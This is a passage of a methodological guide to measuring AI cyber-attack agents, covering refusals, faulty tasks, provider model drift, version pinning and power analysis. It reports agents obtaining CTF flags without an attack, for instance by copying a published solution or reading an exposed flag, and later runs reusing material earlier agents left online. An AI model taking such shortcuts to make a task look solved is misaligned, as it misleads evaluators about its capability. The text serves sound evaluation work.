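| Model | Refusals in 117 runs | Success rate, all runs | Success rate without refusals | Success rate after verification |
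|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% (11 of 11) | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% (77 of 78) | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% (93 of 107) | 72.6% |

For each of the three models, the rate without refusals is 13 to 14 points higher than the rate after verification, perhaps because the models had mostly refused tasks they would have failed anyway. But on BOTS, the defensive benchmark, where none of them had refused anything, their scores also fell by 12 to 14 points between the two tests. Something else may have changed, such as the service behind the models, so this comparison can't show whether dropping refusals overstated their ability.

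The safest approach is to report successes, failures and refusals as three separate counts. Sol's first result then becomes 11 successes, no failures and 106 refusals, from which readers can calculate the rate they need. To measure skill directly, an evaluator needs access without the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute has such access as a trusted testing partner and switches off the filters for this purpose.

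Counts of refusals also depend on how the harness detects them. Kassianik and colleagues looked for apologetic or policy-related phrases in replies without a tool call, and for filter messages from the provider. On Cybench they counted a refusal only if the run failed, but on BOTS they counted any refusal, even if the agent later answered correctly. Fable 5 had refusals in 5 of 93 BOTS runs and still earned 88.4% of the points. The refusal rates on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

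### Tasks that did not work as designed

A fault in the task can also make a run fail. Seah and colleagues searched the logs of their InterCode runs for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout", which suggest a problem with the virtual machine. They found them in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's.

Two tasks illustrate the problem. In Task 7, the agent had to download a file, but the virtual machine could not find the server, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Both models failed all ten of their runs. After 20 failures, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 15% on the success rate, but that limit applies only to the task with the broken connection, not to the skill it was supposed to test. In Task 79, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten runs. An agent could recover by listing the directory,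 so the task tested whether it could work around the error as well as what the designers intended to test.

Removing one task from a set of 79 hardly changes the average. Model E's average of 67.5%, for example, would rise by less than a percentage point without a task it always failed. Faults that affect many tasks matter far more. A language model scanned the InterCode logs and flagged failed internet access in almost all of about 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may have been hard mainly because the agents could not reach the internet.

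Faults could account for most of the difference between the two models, although the calculation that suggests this overcorrects. In the prompt comparison, Model E led Model F on InterCode by 67.5% to 56.5%. If the shares of suspicious failures were the same in those runs, dropping these failures would raise the rates to about 70% and 68%, and shrink the lead from 11 points to 2. This overcorrects because it removes failures while keeping successful runs that met the same faults, and because a timeout may result from an agent's own slow command. Seah and colleagues also note that the affected tasks could still be solved by other means and that a stronger model would probably have solved them.

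They suggest considering whether to exclude tasks on which agents repeatedly meet such faults and fail. An exclusion should then cover all runs of the task by all models, including successes, because excluding only failed runs would most help whichever model failed most often. Repairing the task and running it again is better still. Running a scripted known solution on the evaluation machines before each batch would catch many faults. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

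### Flags obtained without an attack

Broken tasks can produce successes too. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined about 1,400 runs by six models on 240 CTF tasks from four benchmarks. In one InterCode run, the agent could not download the program it was supposed to examine because the server's name did not resolve, as in Task 7. It called the challenge well known and produced the correct flag without running the program. In a Cybench run, another agent could not reach its target and found the flag in a solution the organisers had published. An evaluator who checks only whether the submitted flag matches the correct one would count both runs as successes, although neither task could be solved as designed.

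Milner and colleagues used a language model to label the agent's steps in each run, find the first step that exploited the target, and check whether the flag appeared only after that step. They repeated the analysis with a model from another company. Security researchers then judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had been demonstrated.

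| How the agent obtained the flag | Share of 1,056 flags |
|---|---|
| After an attack visible in the log | 72.9% |
| By reasoning that human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
| Without either kind of support | 16.2% |

Most of the unsupported flags came from poor task design. In 151 cases the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it, while 17 cases involved memory or an outside source. The share of unsupported flags ranged from 8.6% on the small CTFTiny collection to 31.0% on Cybench.

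Counting only flags with a visible attack lowers the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6%. These must be percentage points, because the overall rate falls from about three-quarters of runs to a little over half. This criterion is strict because some puzzles can legitimately be solved by reasoning alone. If flags confirmed to have been derived by reasoning count as successes, the average drop is about 12 points.

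The stricter scoring also changes the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings. However, chance alone could reorder models with similar scores, because there are only six models and each attempted each task once. The model tested explained almost none of the variation in the correction, while the benchmark explained considerably more. Unsupported flags are therefore a larger problem for claims about how much agents can do than for comparisons between agents on the same tasks.

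Finding these cases requires reading whole logs. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword check on the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28.2% of the successes backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it did not separate the two groups. The same command can be part of a careful analysis in one run and reveal an exposed flag in another. This is also a reason to be cautious about the keyword search for machine faults in the joint exercise.

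An agent that took a shortcut to an exposed flag might have carried out the attack if the flag had been hidden. Counting the run as a failure can therefore underestimate the agent's ability, while counting it as a success can overestimate it. Fixing the task and rerunning it for every model avoids both errors.

### When one run affects another

The binomial formula assumes that no run influences another. In AISI's cyber evaluation of 122 runs in July 2026, some later agents found and used material that earlier ones had left on a public website. AISI also found that it had misconfigured some prompts, so agents wrongly believed the task had no solution within its intended scope.

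The 122 runs therefore contain less information than 122 independent ones. The correction for repeated runs of one task applies here too. For example, 120 runs in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, provide as much information as about 22 independent runs. AISI's account does not include the figures needed to calculate its effective sample size. The runs with misconfigured prompts also belong in a separate analysis, because those agents in effect attempted a different task.

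Shared material can bias the success rate as well as make it less certain. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of runs when working alone, but the first success leaves behind a solution that the agent finds and uses in every later run. A series of 20 runs would then have an expected success rate of about 60%. A Wilson interval around that figure would describe the series rather than the agent's ability to succeed alone, and adding more runs would move the expected rate closer to 100%.

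Plotting results in the order of the runs can reveal such effects. Erdem's comparison of the first and last 50 runs detected the outage, and a solution passed from run to run would cause a rise instead of a fall. But the check is weak with only ten runs. Even a change from no successes in the first five runs to three in the last five gives p = 0.17. Evaluators therefore have to prevent contact between runs. Besides restoring the machines, they should give each run new accounts and block agents from writing anywhere a later run can read.

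## Changes in the model behind the name, and how to pin a version

Provider drift is a change over time in how a hosted model behaves under an unchanged name. The evaluator sends requests to that name, and the provider decides which model answers. Unlike the outage in Erdem's study, which left 91 error messages in the log, a change in the model often leaves none, and the responses look much as they did the day before. If the change happens in the middle of a test, the published success rate mixes the results of two systems.

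A model's name may be an alias, a label that the provider can move from one snapshot (a saved version of a model) to another. The provider may also keep the name but change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the filters around the model, or the servers and software that run it. If the provider retires the model, requests fail or go to a successor. Version pinning means fixing and recording the exact model snapshot, settings, harness and environment. It works well against moving aliases but less well against changes on the provider's servers, and it cannot keep a retired model available.

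### Aliases that move

On 19 May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and pointed the name "gemini-flash-latest" to it, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which copies Google's changelog. A test run under that name from 15 to 25 May would have covered two models. Models for security work also have such names. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists two access tiers for approved defenders, released in August 2026, as "daybreak-red-latest" and "daybreak-blue-latest".

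A provider can redirect a model name to a different version even when the name contains a date, and users have less reason to expect this than with a name that ends in "latest". In May 2025 Google announced that the 03-25 name for Gemini 2.5 Pro now pointed to the 05-06 version. A user then reported in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, that Google had made the switch and then apparently undone it. A reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, says that Google later redirected the 05-06 name to "gemini-2.5-pro".

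The user in the first thread could check which model had answered because Google's responses name it in the "modelVersion" field. Evaluators should store this field for every response, since recording it only at the start would have missed a switch in either direction.

### New behaviour under a familiar name

The best-known early evidence of drift comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

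One objection is that such tests measure behaviour rather than ability. A model that gave the same answer for every number would score 50% if half of them were prime, so a new habit of answering "composite" could cause most of the drop without any loss of mathematical skill. This is compatible with the study, which found that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions and named this as a common factor behind many of the changes.

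For a cyber evaluation, the objection affects the explanation of the score more than the score itself. An agent that stops writing commands in the format its harness expects will fail every task, however much it knows about security. Its old success rate no longer describes its performance in that harness, though a small fix to the harness might restore that rate.

*ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT every month and found that scores changed in steps. On a reading test, the score dropped from 58% in March to 48% in April. On a test of recognising emotions, it rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell back to 25.1% in September. Comparing only June and September would have shown almost no change.

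More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes their result, adds that the provider could point this name to an updated version, so a change of version may explain the reversal.

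Some answers change even when the model stays the same. According to the same review of earlier work, a single version in the 2023 comparison gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again.

Filters can decide the result of a cyber test. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most Cybench runs until OpenAI verified the account used by Kassianik and colleagues. The model's name stayed the same, so the account's level of access is part of the version.

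### The same model on faulty servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how server faults can degrade a model. Three such faults overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
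| A misconfiguration inserted out-of-place characters, such as Thai script in English text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| A compiler fault could drop the most likely next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share was much lower on Amazon Bedrock, where it peaked at 0.18%, and on Google Cloud, where it stayed below 0.0004%. Two laboratories testing "Sonnet 4" on the same day through different sellers could therefore have encountered the fault at quite different rates.

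A small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of agent runs, because each run makes many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, 55% of runs with 100 requests contain at least one. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there. Compared with independent misrouting, this affects fewer runs but misroutes more requests in each affected run. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

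Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem. The company says it relied too much on noisy tests and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Such problems can be hard to detect statistically. Suppose an agent normally succeeds in 80% of runs, but 16% of runs get stuck on a bad server and succeed half as often as usual. The overall success rate drops to 73.6%, and detecting this drop with 80% power takes about 680 runs from before the problem began and 680 from after. If only 0.8% of runs were affected, it would take about 245,000 runs from each period.

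On 27 October 2026 OpenAI opened another such incident, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which listed three parts of its API as affected. The first notice gave no cause. OpenAI's availability figures combine all models and customer tiers, so they are a poor check on any one model. An evaluator with runs from that day would have to look for the effect in her own data.

### New defaults in the provider's harness

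Some evaluators test a provider's own agent, in which case the harness can change as well as the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Claude's quality to three changes in the company's products, none of which affected the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. It restored the high setting on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour. A bug made Claude Code delete it again at every later turn, so the model continued without the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction limiting the length of answers, and removed it on 20 April after one evaluation showed a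 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm from the length limit, and code reviews and automated tests had missed the reasoning bug. Recording "Claude Opus 4.6, default settings" would not have distinguished a February test from a March one. Evaluators should set the effort level explicitly and record the version number of the agent software.

### Retirement

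Retirement sets a deadline for anyone who wants to repeat an evaluation. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. Its own list shows three months for GPT-4o mini, less than the six-month minimum, with notice dated 14 October 2026 and shutdown set for 14 January 2027.

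The terms for previews matter for cyber evaluations because specialised models can appear as previews first. OpenAI is retiring "gpt-5.5-cyber-preview" on 1 February 2027 and recommends replacing it with the most capable cyber model available to the customer. Two laboratories following that advice could end up with different models if their access differs.

Resellers set their own retirement dates. GitHub (2026) planned to remove Sonnet 4.5 from its Copilot service on 1 September, three months before Anthropic's own date. Dates may also differ between one company's platforms. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user pointed out that one Google page gave no shutdown date for the model and another gave 20 October 2026.

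A request for a retired model may return an error or be redirected to a newer model. Google Cloud says that such requests typically return an error. But according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced on 2 November 2026 that its Gemini API would automatically route requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models from 1 December. An error is better for an evaluator, because a redirected test continues and produces a plausible score for the wrong model.

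Erdem's Claude results can no longer be repeated on Anthropic's API, because Anthropic retired the tested model in June 2026, a month after the preprint appeared. The retirement also rules out running the further batch that Erdem had planned at temperature zero to find out whether Claude's different temperature had mattered. Claude 4.7 and later models can't be used for that experiment either, because the API now rejects any temperature other than the default for them.

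### Why more runs do not help

Chance errors shrink as the number of runs grows, but drift causes a bias, which does not. If a share w of the runs takes place after a change, the expected score is

(1 − w) · p₁ + w · p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates before and after. Suppose that they are 80% and 60%, that half the runs fall on each side, and that the evaluator wants to know the rate of the version she started with. The expected score is 70%. Her typical error is about 17 percentage points with 10 runs, 11 with 100 and 10 with 1,000, and it will never go below 10. If 700 of 1,000 runs succeed, the Wilson interval runs from 67% to 73% and contains neither version's true rate.

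Comparisons suffer more when the evaluator tests one model after another, because the model and the date then change together. Take two models that both succeed in 80% of runs. Between the two tests, something they share changes, such as their provider's servers or the machine that hosts the range, and the second model succeeds in only 60%. The probability that a significance test declares a difference between the two equal models is then about

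- 17% with 10 runs per model,
- 40% with 30,
- 88% with 100.

More runs make the false conclusion more likely. Erdem's separate blocks of runs were exposed to this problem.

### Random order in short rounds

Interleaving means running every model once per round, in a new random order each time, so that model and date are not correlated. If a change that affects all models happens between two rounds, it affects them equally. If it happens during a round, the number of runs completed before the change differs by at most one between models. With 100 rounds, a change that lowers every model's score by 20 points would shift the difference between two models by at most 0.2 points.

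Switching models after every run can be slow, for instance when a local model takes a long time to load. Short blocks in the order A, B, B, A are a compromise. Both models then have the same average position in time, so a steady decline cancels out. A sudden drop may not cancel completely. If it comes right after the first block, it affects all of B's runs but only half of A's, so half the drop remains in the comparison.

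Interleaving has no such effect when only one provider changes its model. That model's score will still be an average of two versions, but the other models serve as a control. If model A falls from 80% to 60% between the first and second half of the rounds while model B stays level, the range and the harness are unlikely causes. On the scale of Cohen's h, the difference between the two models' changes has twice the variance of a single model's change, so this comparison needs about twice as many runs in each half.

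The evaluator should also keep the results in time order and plot them. A plot may show a sudden change in scores that an overall average would hide. If she knows when the model changed, she can analyse the two versions separately.

### Sentinel tasks and their cost

A sentinel task is a fixed task rerun at intervals to detect changes in the provider's model. The evaluator measures the agent's success rate on it before, during and after the main test. The sentinel needs its own frozen harness and machine images, because otherwise an improvement to the harness would look like a change in the model. It should also stay private, since a new version of the model may have been trained on published tasks and solutions.

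The formula for comparing two agents also gives the sample size needed to compare an agent with an earlier version of itself, again with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Success rate before and after | Cohen's h | Runs needed before, and again after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 0.12 | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | 0.23 | about 290 |
| 80% to 60% | 0.44 | about 80 |
| 80% to 50% | 0.64 | about 38 |

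Detecting a drop from 80% to 60% takes about 160 runs in total. At $10 per run, the average in AISI's experiment with large budgets, this would cost $1,600. The same number of runs on The Last Ones could use 16 billion tokens. Sentinel tasks therefore have to be small. A task that costs 50 cents per run brings the total down to $80, but it may not reveal a fault that appears only in long runs, such as the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning in resumed sessions.

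Many of the runs are needed only once, to establish a baseline. Once the baseline has 400 runs, about 45 new runs are enough to detect the same drop. The baseline is useful only while the harness, task and settings stay the same.

Frequent checks create false alarms. If an unchanged model is checked weekly at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. A stricter threshold that keeps the yearly chance near 5% raises the requirement from 80 runs on each side to about 175. Repeating the check after an alarm and acting only if the second check also raises one often takes fewer runs. This lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 12%, provided that the baseline is large enough to add little error.

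Repeating a few hundred short, fixed questions is a cheaper way to get an early warning. If the answers suddenly change more often than usual, that suggests something is different. This does not show whether the agent has become better or worse at attacking networks, so the evaluator would then do sentinel runs. Anthropic took a related approach after its 2025 faults, developing tests that better distinguish working from broken servers and planning to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

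### A drift probe that found nothing

Junjie Chen (2026), who was not involved in the ChatGPT comparison, reports a drift probe from a study of customer-service agents in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. In one experiment, Chen translated the agent's policy, tool descriptions, and error messages into Chinese, one category at a time, and measured how often an agent "collapsed", meaning that it sent a series of nearly empty replies and stopped making progress.

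Partway through its 3,240 runs, the experiment stopped for less than an hour while the computing platform rebuilt its environment. The probe covered intervals about ten times as long and found no evidence that the model had changed. Chen still does not rule out a change, because the provider offers no fixed model version. The paper gives neither the number of runs in the probe nor its results, so readers cannot tell how large a change the probe could have detected. For example, ten runs before and ten after would detect a drop from 80% to 60% only about one time in six.

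The gap between this experiment and the results it is compared with is larger. The runs with everything in English, and those with all three texts in Chinese, came from batches run at least a day earlier. If the probe's intervals were roughly ten times as long as an interruption of under an hour, they were shorter than about ten hours and did not cover this gap.

Chen sensibly separates the findings that could survive a small drift from the rest. Collapses were 5 to 9 percentage points less frequent with a single translated text than with the English version. Full translation gave a similar reduction of 8 points in the older data, so a change that affected only the newer batch cannot easily explain the whole pattern. But translating only the tool descriptions reduced collapses by just 1.11 points more than full translation. The 95% interval for that difference excludes zero, yet a slight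 change at the provider between the batches could have produced it. Chen therefore does not treat the ranking of the three texts as established, and notes that repeating all versions in the same period would settle it.

### The pinning record

A pinning record lets another laboratory reconstruct a test as far as the provider allows, and helps to find the cause when results differ.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
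|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The name requested and the name returned with each response | Google redirected even dated names |
| Fingerprint | Any code the provider returns for its server configuration | It can expose a change of servers under one model name |
| API version | Version of the interface and of the client library | Anthropic's current Python library no longer accepts a temperature |
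| Dates | Start and end of every request, in universal time | Readers can match runs with later incident reports |
| Region and reseller | The company and location that served the model | The 2025 routing fault peaked at 16% on one platform and 0.18% on another |
| Sampling settings | Every value sent, and the default for every value left out | Erdem's harness never sent Claude a temperature |
| Reasoning settings | The effort level and any limit on reasoning tokens | Claude Code's default changed twice in five weeks |
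| Safety filters | Access tier, account verification, filters switched on or off | They can turn successes into refusals |
| Harness commit | The code's exact revision, with all prompts, timeouts and retry rules | One added instruction lowered a score by 3% |
| Container and range images | A digest of each image, and the state to which each machine is restored | Image labels can move just as model aliases do |

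A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different code. Each run should have its own list, because several of the items can change between runs.

Evaluators should store prompts and grading code themselves, because OpenAI has scheduled both its stored prompts and its evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's model list also includes an optional "shutdown_date" field, which a harness can check before starting a long test.

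Complete logs are also worth keeping, because they allow runs to be regraded after the model is no longer available. Chen found that a grading fault had inflated the success rate across 4,320 runs. The provider could not reproduce the original model, but the logs contained every tool call. Replaying those calls on a clean database corrected the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% without querying a model again. The same method could work on a cyber range if the evaluator can restore its machines and the commands still produce the same results. Where the results differ, it is safer to regrade from machine states recorded at the end of each run.

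### What pinning cannot fix

Even with a pinned name, evaluators depend on the provider to serve the model consistently. Anthropic's three server faults affected models with exact dated identifiers, and nothing the evaluator recorded would have prevented them. A fingerprint helps only if the provider changes it whenever something relevant changes. Pinning also does not remove the ordinary variation between runs, which occurs even at temperature zero.

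Pinning a version also narrows the estimand. A success rate for one snapshot, in one region and with one set of filters, describes only that combination. Attackers and defenders may be using a newer version by the time the results appear. To describe the service as customers experience it over several months, the evaluator would do better to spread runs across those months and report the variation between dates.

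### Open-weight models as a reference

An evaluator who downloads a model's weights can keep the same files for years and confirm with a digest that they have not changed. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B is the only one of the four models in Erdem's study that another laboratory can run without depending on a provider's retirement schedule.

The advantage applies only to weights that the evaluator stores and runs herself. A hosting company can withdraw an open model just as it can any other. Snowflake announced in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that it would stop offering OpenAI's two open models, OSS 120B and OSS 20B, on 1 May. A host may also run the model at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change its answers. Even on her own machines, the evaluator has to keep the same tokeniser, template for turning a conversation into model input, numerical precision, serving software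 and type of processor. Faults like those at Anthropic can occur there too, but she can restore the old software and test again.

Open models cannot replace closed ones in most cyber evaluations, because governments want to know about the strongest systems. On The Last Ones, the open model Kimi K3 fell well short of the best closed models. A weaker model can still serve as a reference if its success rate on the sentinel tasks is far enough from both 0% and 100% to rise or fall.

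Such a model is most useful as a control in every round of an interleaved test. If both it and the hosted model perform worse, the evaluator should first inspect the range and the harness. If only the hosted model does, she has reason to suspect the provider. The control can be more sensitive if the serving software makes repeated output identical. The model should then produce the same first command every time it gets the same input, and the first difference between two logs marks where the environment returned something new.

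## Planning and reporting a comparison of two agents

*PentestChain* (Patel, Almaiah and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for comparing attack agents. The system it presents chooses most attacks from a fixed list and uses small language models for supporting tasks. The planned comparison includes at least ten runs per configuration, confidence intervals, effect sizes, a correction for multiple tests, and a sample size chosen by power analysis to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. The plan is also to rerun two rival agents on the same tasks instead of quoting published scores, and to count refusals separately from infrastructure errors.

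Patel and colleagues have not yet carried out this protocol. A table in the paper marks the results on public benchmarks, the rival agents' results and the tests of individual components as "Projected", and the paper omits the power analysis. The measured data are ten runs on five targets, with four runs on one target and one or two on each of the others. Of two runs on the same Windows machine, one found 530 open ports and produced two successful exploits, while the other found 315 and produced none. In their conclusion, they still claim effectiveness comparable to that of systems that use expensive models, but none of those systems ran on these targets. Elsewhere they are more careful and treat only their cost result as settled.

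Detecting a 10-point difference between success rates near 50% takes about 390 independent runs per agent, so the protocol's ten runs would be enough only if they mean ten runs on every task, pooled over many tasks. AutoPenBench, one of the planned benchmarks, has 33 tasks, so each agent would make 330 runs. With the variances from the earlier 40-task example and a correlation of 0.8 between the agents' results, the power to detect a 10-point difference would be 91% for those 33 tasks but only 58% for tasks of that kind in general.

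### A plan with numbers

Suppose a laboratory uses agent A to test its own systems and is considering switching to agent B. The evaluator first writes down the estimand, which is the difference between the agents' chances of success in a single run, averaged over professional-level CTF tasks like those in her private collection. She fixes the token budget, the harness and both model versions. She chooses single-run success over pass@k because the laboratory will normally run the agent once per system.

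Next she chooses the smallest difference that matters. Switching would mean rewriting part of the harness, which the laboratory considers worthwhile for a gain of at least 10 points. She has to base this number on what would justify switching, because a difference chosen to suit the budget only justifies a sample size she has already picked.

She has $12,000. A run costs $10, and checking and repairing a task costs $40. A pilot on other tasks suggests the same variances and correlation as before. With T tasks and K runs per agent on each, the variance formula for a paired comparison gives

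Var(difference) = (0.04 + 0.30/K) / T

where 0.04 reflects how much the gap between the agents varies from task to task and 0.30 is the combined run-to-run variance of the two agents. Every row below spends the whole budget.

| Runs per agent on each task | Tasks | Total runs | Standard error of the difference | Power for 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 4.1 points | 68% |
| 2 | 150 | 600 | 3.6 points | 80% |
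| 4 | 100 | 800 | 3.4 points | 84% |
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.7 points | 76% |
| 28 | 20 | 1,120 | 5.0 points | 51% |

She chooses 100 tasks with four runs each. The design with the most runs has the least power because it has only 20 tasks, and repeating them more often can't make up for having so few. The pilot variances are uncertain, so she also tries a less favourable correlation between the agents, 0.6 instead of 0.8, which lowers her power to 72%.

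She divides the tasks at random into four batches of 25. In each batch, both agents attempt every task four times, and a computer puts these 200 runs in random order.

The rules for exclusions and retries also have to exist before the first run. Hers are:

- The harness resends a request only if no usable response arrived. If an outage outlasts the retries, she repeats every run that was under way during it, including successful ones.
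- Refusals count as failures, since the laboratory cannot use an agent that refuses, but they get their own line in the table.
- If a scripted solution shows that a task is broken, she repairs it and reruns it for both agents, or removes it for both.
- Reviewers who do not know which agent produced a log check whether each success involved an attack.

For the main analysis, she subtracts A's success rate from B's on each task and averages the 100 differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √100. Each task enters the calculation once, so she does not treat repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence.

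A mixed model is a reasonable alternative. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses one with a separate effect for each question to compare the same AI systems through two interfaces, and checks the result with 10,000 bootstrap resamples of the questions. The estimated variance between questions was ten times the variance between systems, so an analysis that ignored question difficulty would have been far less precise. Evaluators can run both analyses, but they should name the main one in advance so that they can't choose whichever gives the result they prefer.

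Her results table might look like this.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | 400 | 400 |
| Successes | 212 | 248 |
| Reached the token limit | 121 | 96 |
| Stopped without success | 55 | 52 |
| Refused | 12 | 4 |
| Runs replaced after an outage | 9 | 7 |
| Success rate (95% interval for tasks of this kind) | 53% (46% to 60%) | 62% (55% to 69%) |
| Cost per success | $20 | $15 |

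The difference is 9 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 16. This interval excludes zero, although the two agents' individual intervals overlap. Leaving out refusals would reduce the difference to about 8 points.

Agent B is therefore probably better, but the gain could be well below the 10 points that would justify switching. This can happen despite her power analysis, which only made it likely that a true 10-point gain would produce an estimate significantly different from zero. Showing that the gain is at least 10 points is harder. If the true gain were exactly 10 points, the lower limit of the interval would exceed 10 only 2.5% of the time. A laboratory that needs to show a gain of at least 10 points must plan for that test instead, and it will usually succeed only if the true gain is much larger than 10.

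### Stopping early

Checking results as they come in and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 raises the chance of a false positive. Even if the two agents are equally good, the observed difference fluctuates around zero as runs accumulate, and each test is another chance to find it far enough from zero to count as significant. With one test at the end, the chance of a false positive is 5%. With a test after each of four equal batches it is about 13%, and with 20 tests about 25%. An evaluator who could keep adding runs and testing forever would eventually find a "significant" difference with certainty.

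Sequential tests allow early stopping by requiring stronger evidence at each look at the data than a single test would. Stuart Pocock's design for clinical trials, which *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) cites, uses the same stricter threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's design uses a very strict threshold at first and nearly the usual one at the end. The next table applies both designs to the plan above.

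| Rule | p-value needed after batches 1, 2, 3 and 4 | False positives | Power for 10 points | Average batches if the true gain is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 0.05 (batch 4 only) | 5% | 84% | 4 |
| Pocock | 0.018 each time | 5% | 77% | 2.8 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.00005, 0.004, 0.019, 0.043 | 5% | 83% | 3.2 |

For this evaluator, the O'Brien–Fleming design is the better choice. It lowers power by one percentage point and saves about $2,400 on average if the true gain is 10 points, provided she prepares each batch of tasks only when she needs it. If the true gain is 20 points, she will need about half the batches on average.

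However, a comparison that stops early tends to exaggerate the difference. Under this design, she can stop after two batches in B's favour only if she observes a gain of at least 13.7 points. If the true gain is 10 points, every comparison that stops there in B's favour overstates it. She should report when and why she stopped, and use an interval that accounts for the stopping rule.

Both designs require her to plan the number of looks, but anytime-valid methods do not, because their intervals remain valid whenever she stops. *CELEUS* (2026), which develops such a method for language models, notes that intervals from many adaptive evaluations can become invalid when the evaluator keeps checking them and uses the data to decide when to stop.

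One way to build such a test is to bet against the idea that the agents are equally good. The evaluator starts with an imaginary dollar and gives each agent one run on each of a series of new tasks. Before each task, she bets 40% of her current stake, at even odds, that B will succeed and A will fail rather than the reverse. If both succeed or both fail, the bet is cancelled. If the agents are equally good, these bets are fair, and the probability that her stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she continues. She can therefore declare B better as soon as her stake reaches $20. If B wins 70% of the tasks that only one agent solves, reaching $20 takes just under 40 such tasks on average. She also has to pay for the runs on tasks that both agents solve or both fail.

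Bayesian methods are another way to decide when to stop an evaluation. *Knowing When to Stop* relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the prior but not on the reason for stopping. This principle holds within Bayesian inference, but it does not keep the false-positive rate at 5%. If the agents are equal and the evaluator stops as soon as a 95% credible interval for their difference excludes zero, she will wrongly find a difference more often than most readers would expect from the 95% figure. It is much safer to stop when the interval is narrow enough, whichever agent leads. The paper also notes that the decision to stop may be invalid if a model changes during the evaluation.

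### Deciding whether an agent crosses a danger threshold

The plan so far treats the two agents alike, and a wrong conclusion in either direction does about the same harm. In a decision about a danger threshold, the two errors have different consequences. A developer might decide to restrict an agent if it can complete a certain cyber range in at least 10% of runs. If the evaluator misses this capability, attackers may get it. A false alarm delays a release or keeps a useful tool from defenders, which is also harmful, but perhaps less so.

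Let P be the probability, given the data, that the true success rate is above the threshold. Restricting the agent has the lower expected cost if

P > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

where the two costs are those of a false alarm and of a missed capability. If a miss costs 20 times as much, the right-hand side is 1/21, and the developer should restrict the agent unless P is below about 5%. This is roughly the same as requiring a one-sided 95% upper bound below the threshold. The ratio of 20 is a judgement about consequences, and no number of runs can supply it.

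A test for a significant difference is the wrong test here, because a small sample can make a dangerous agent look similar to a safe one. Suppose an older agent that everyone considers safe failed all ten runs, and a new agent succeeds in 3 of 10. Fisher's test gives p = 0.21, so the difference is not significant, yet the exact upper bound on the new agent's success rate is 61%, six times the threshold. A rule that restricts only agents with significantly higher scores would therefore reward a developer for testing less.

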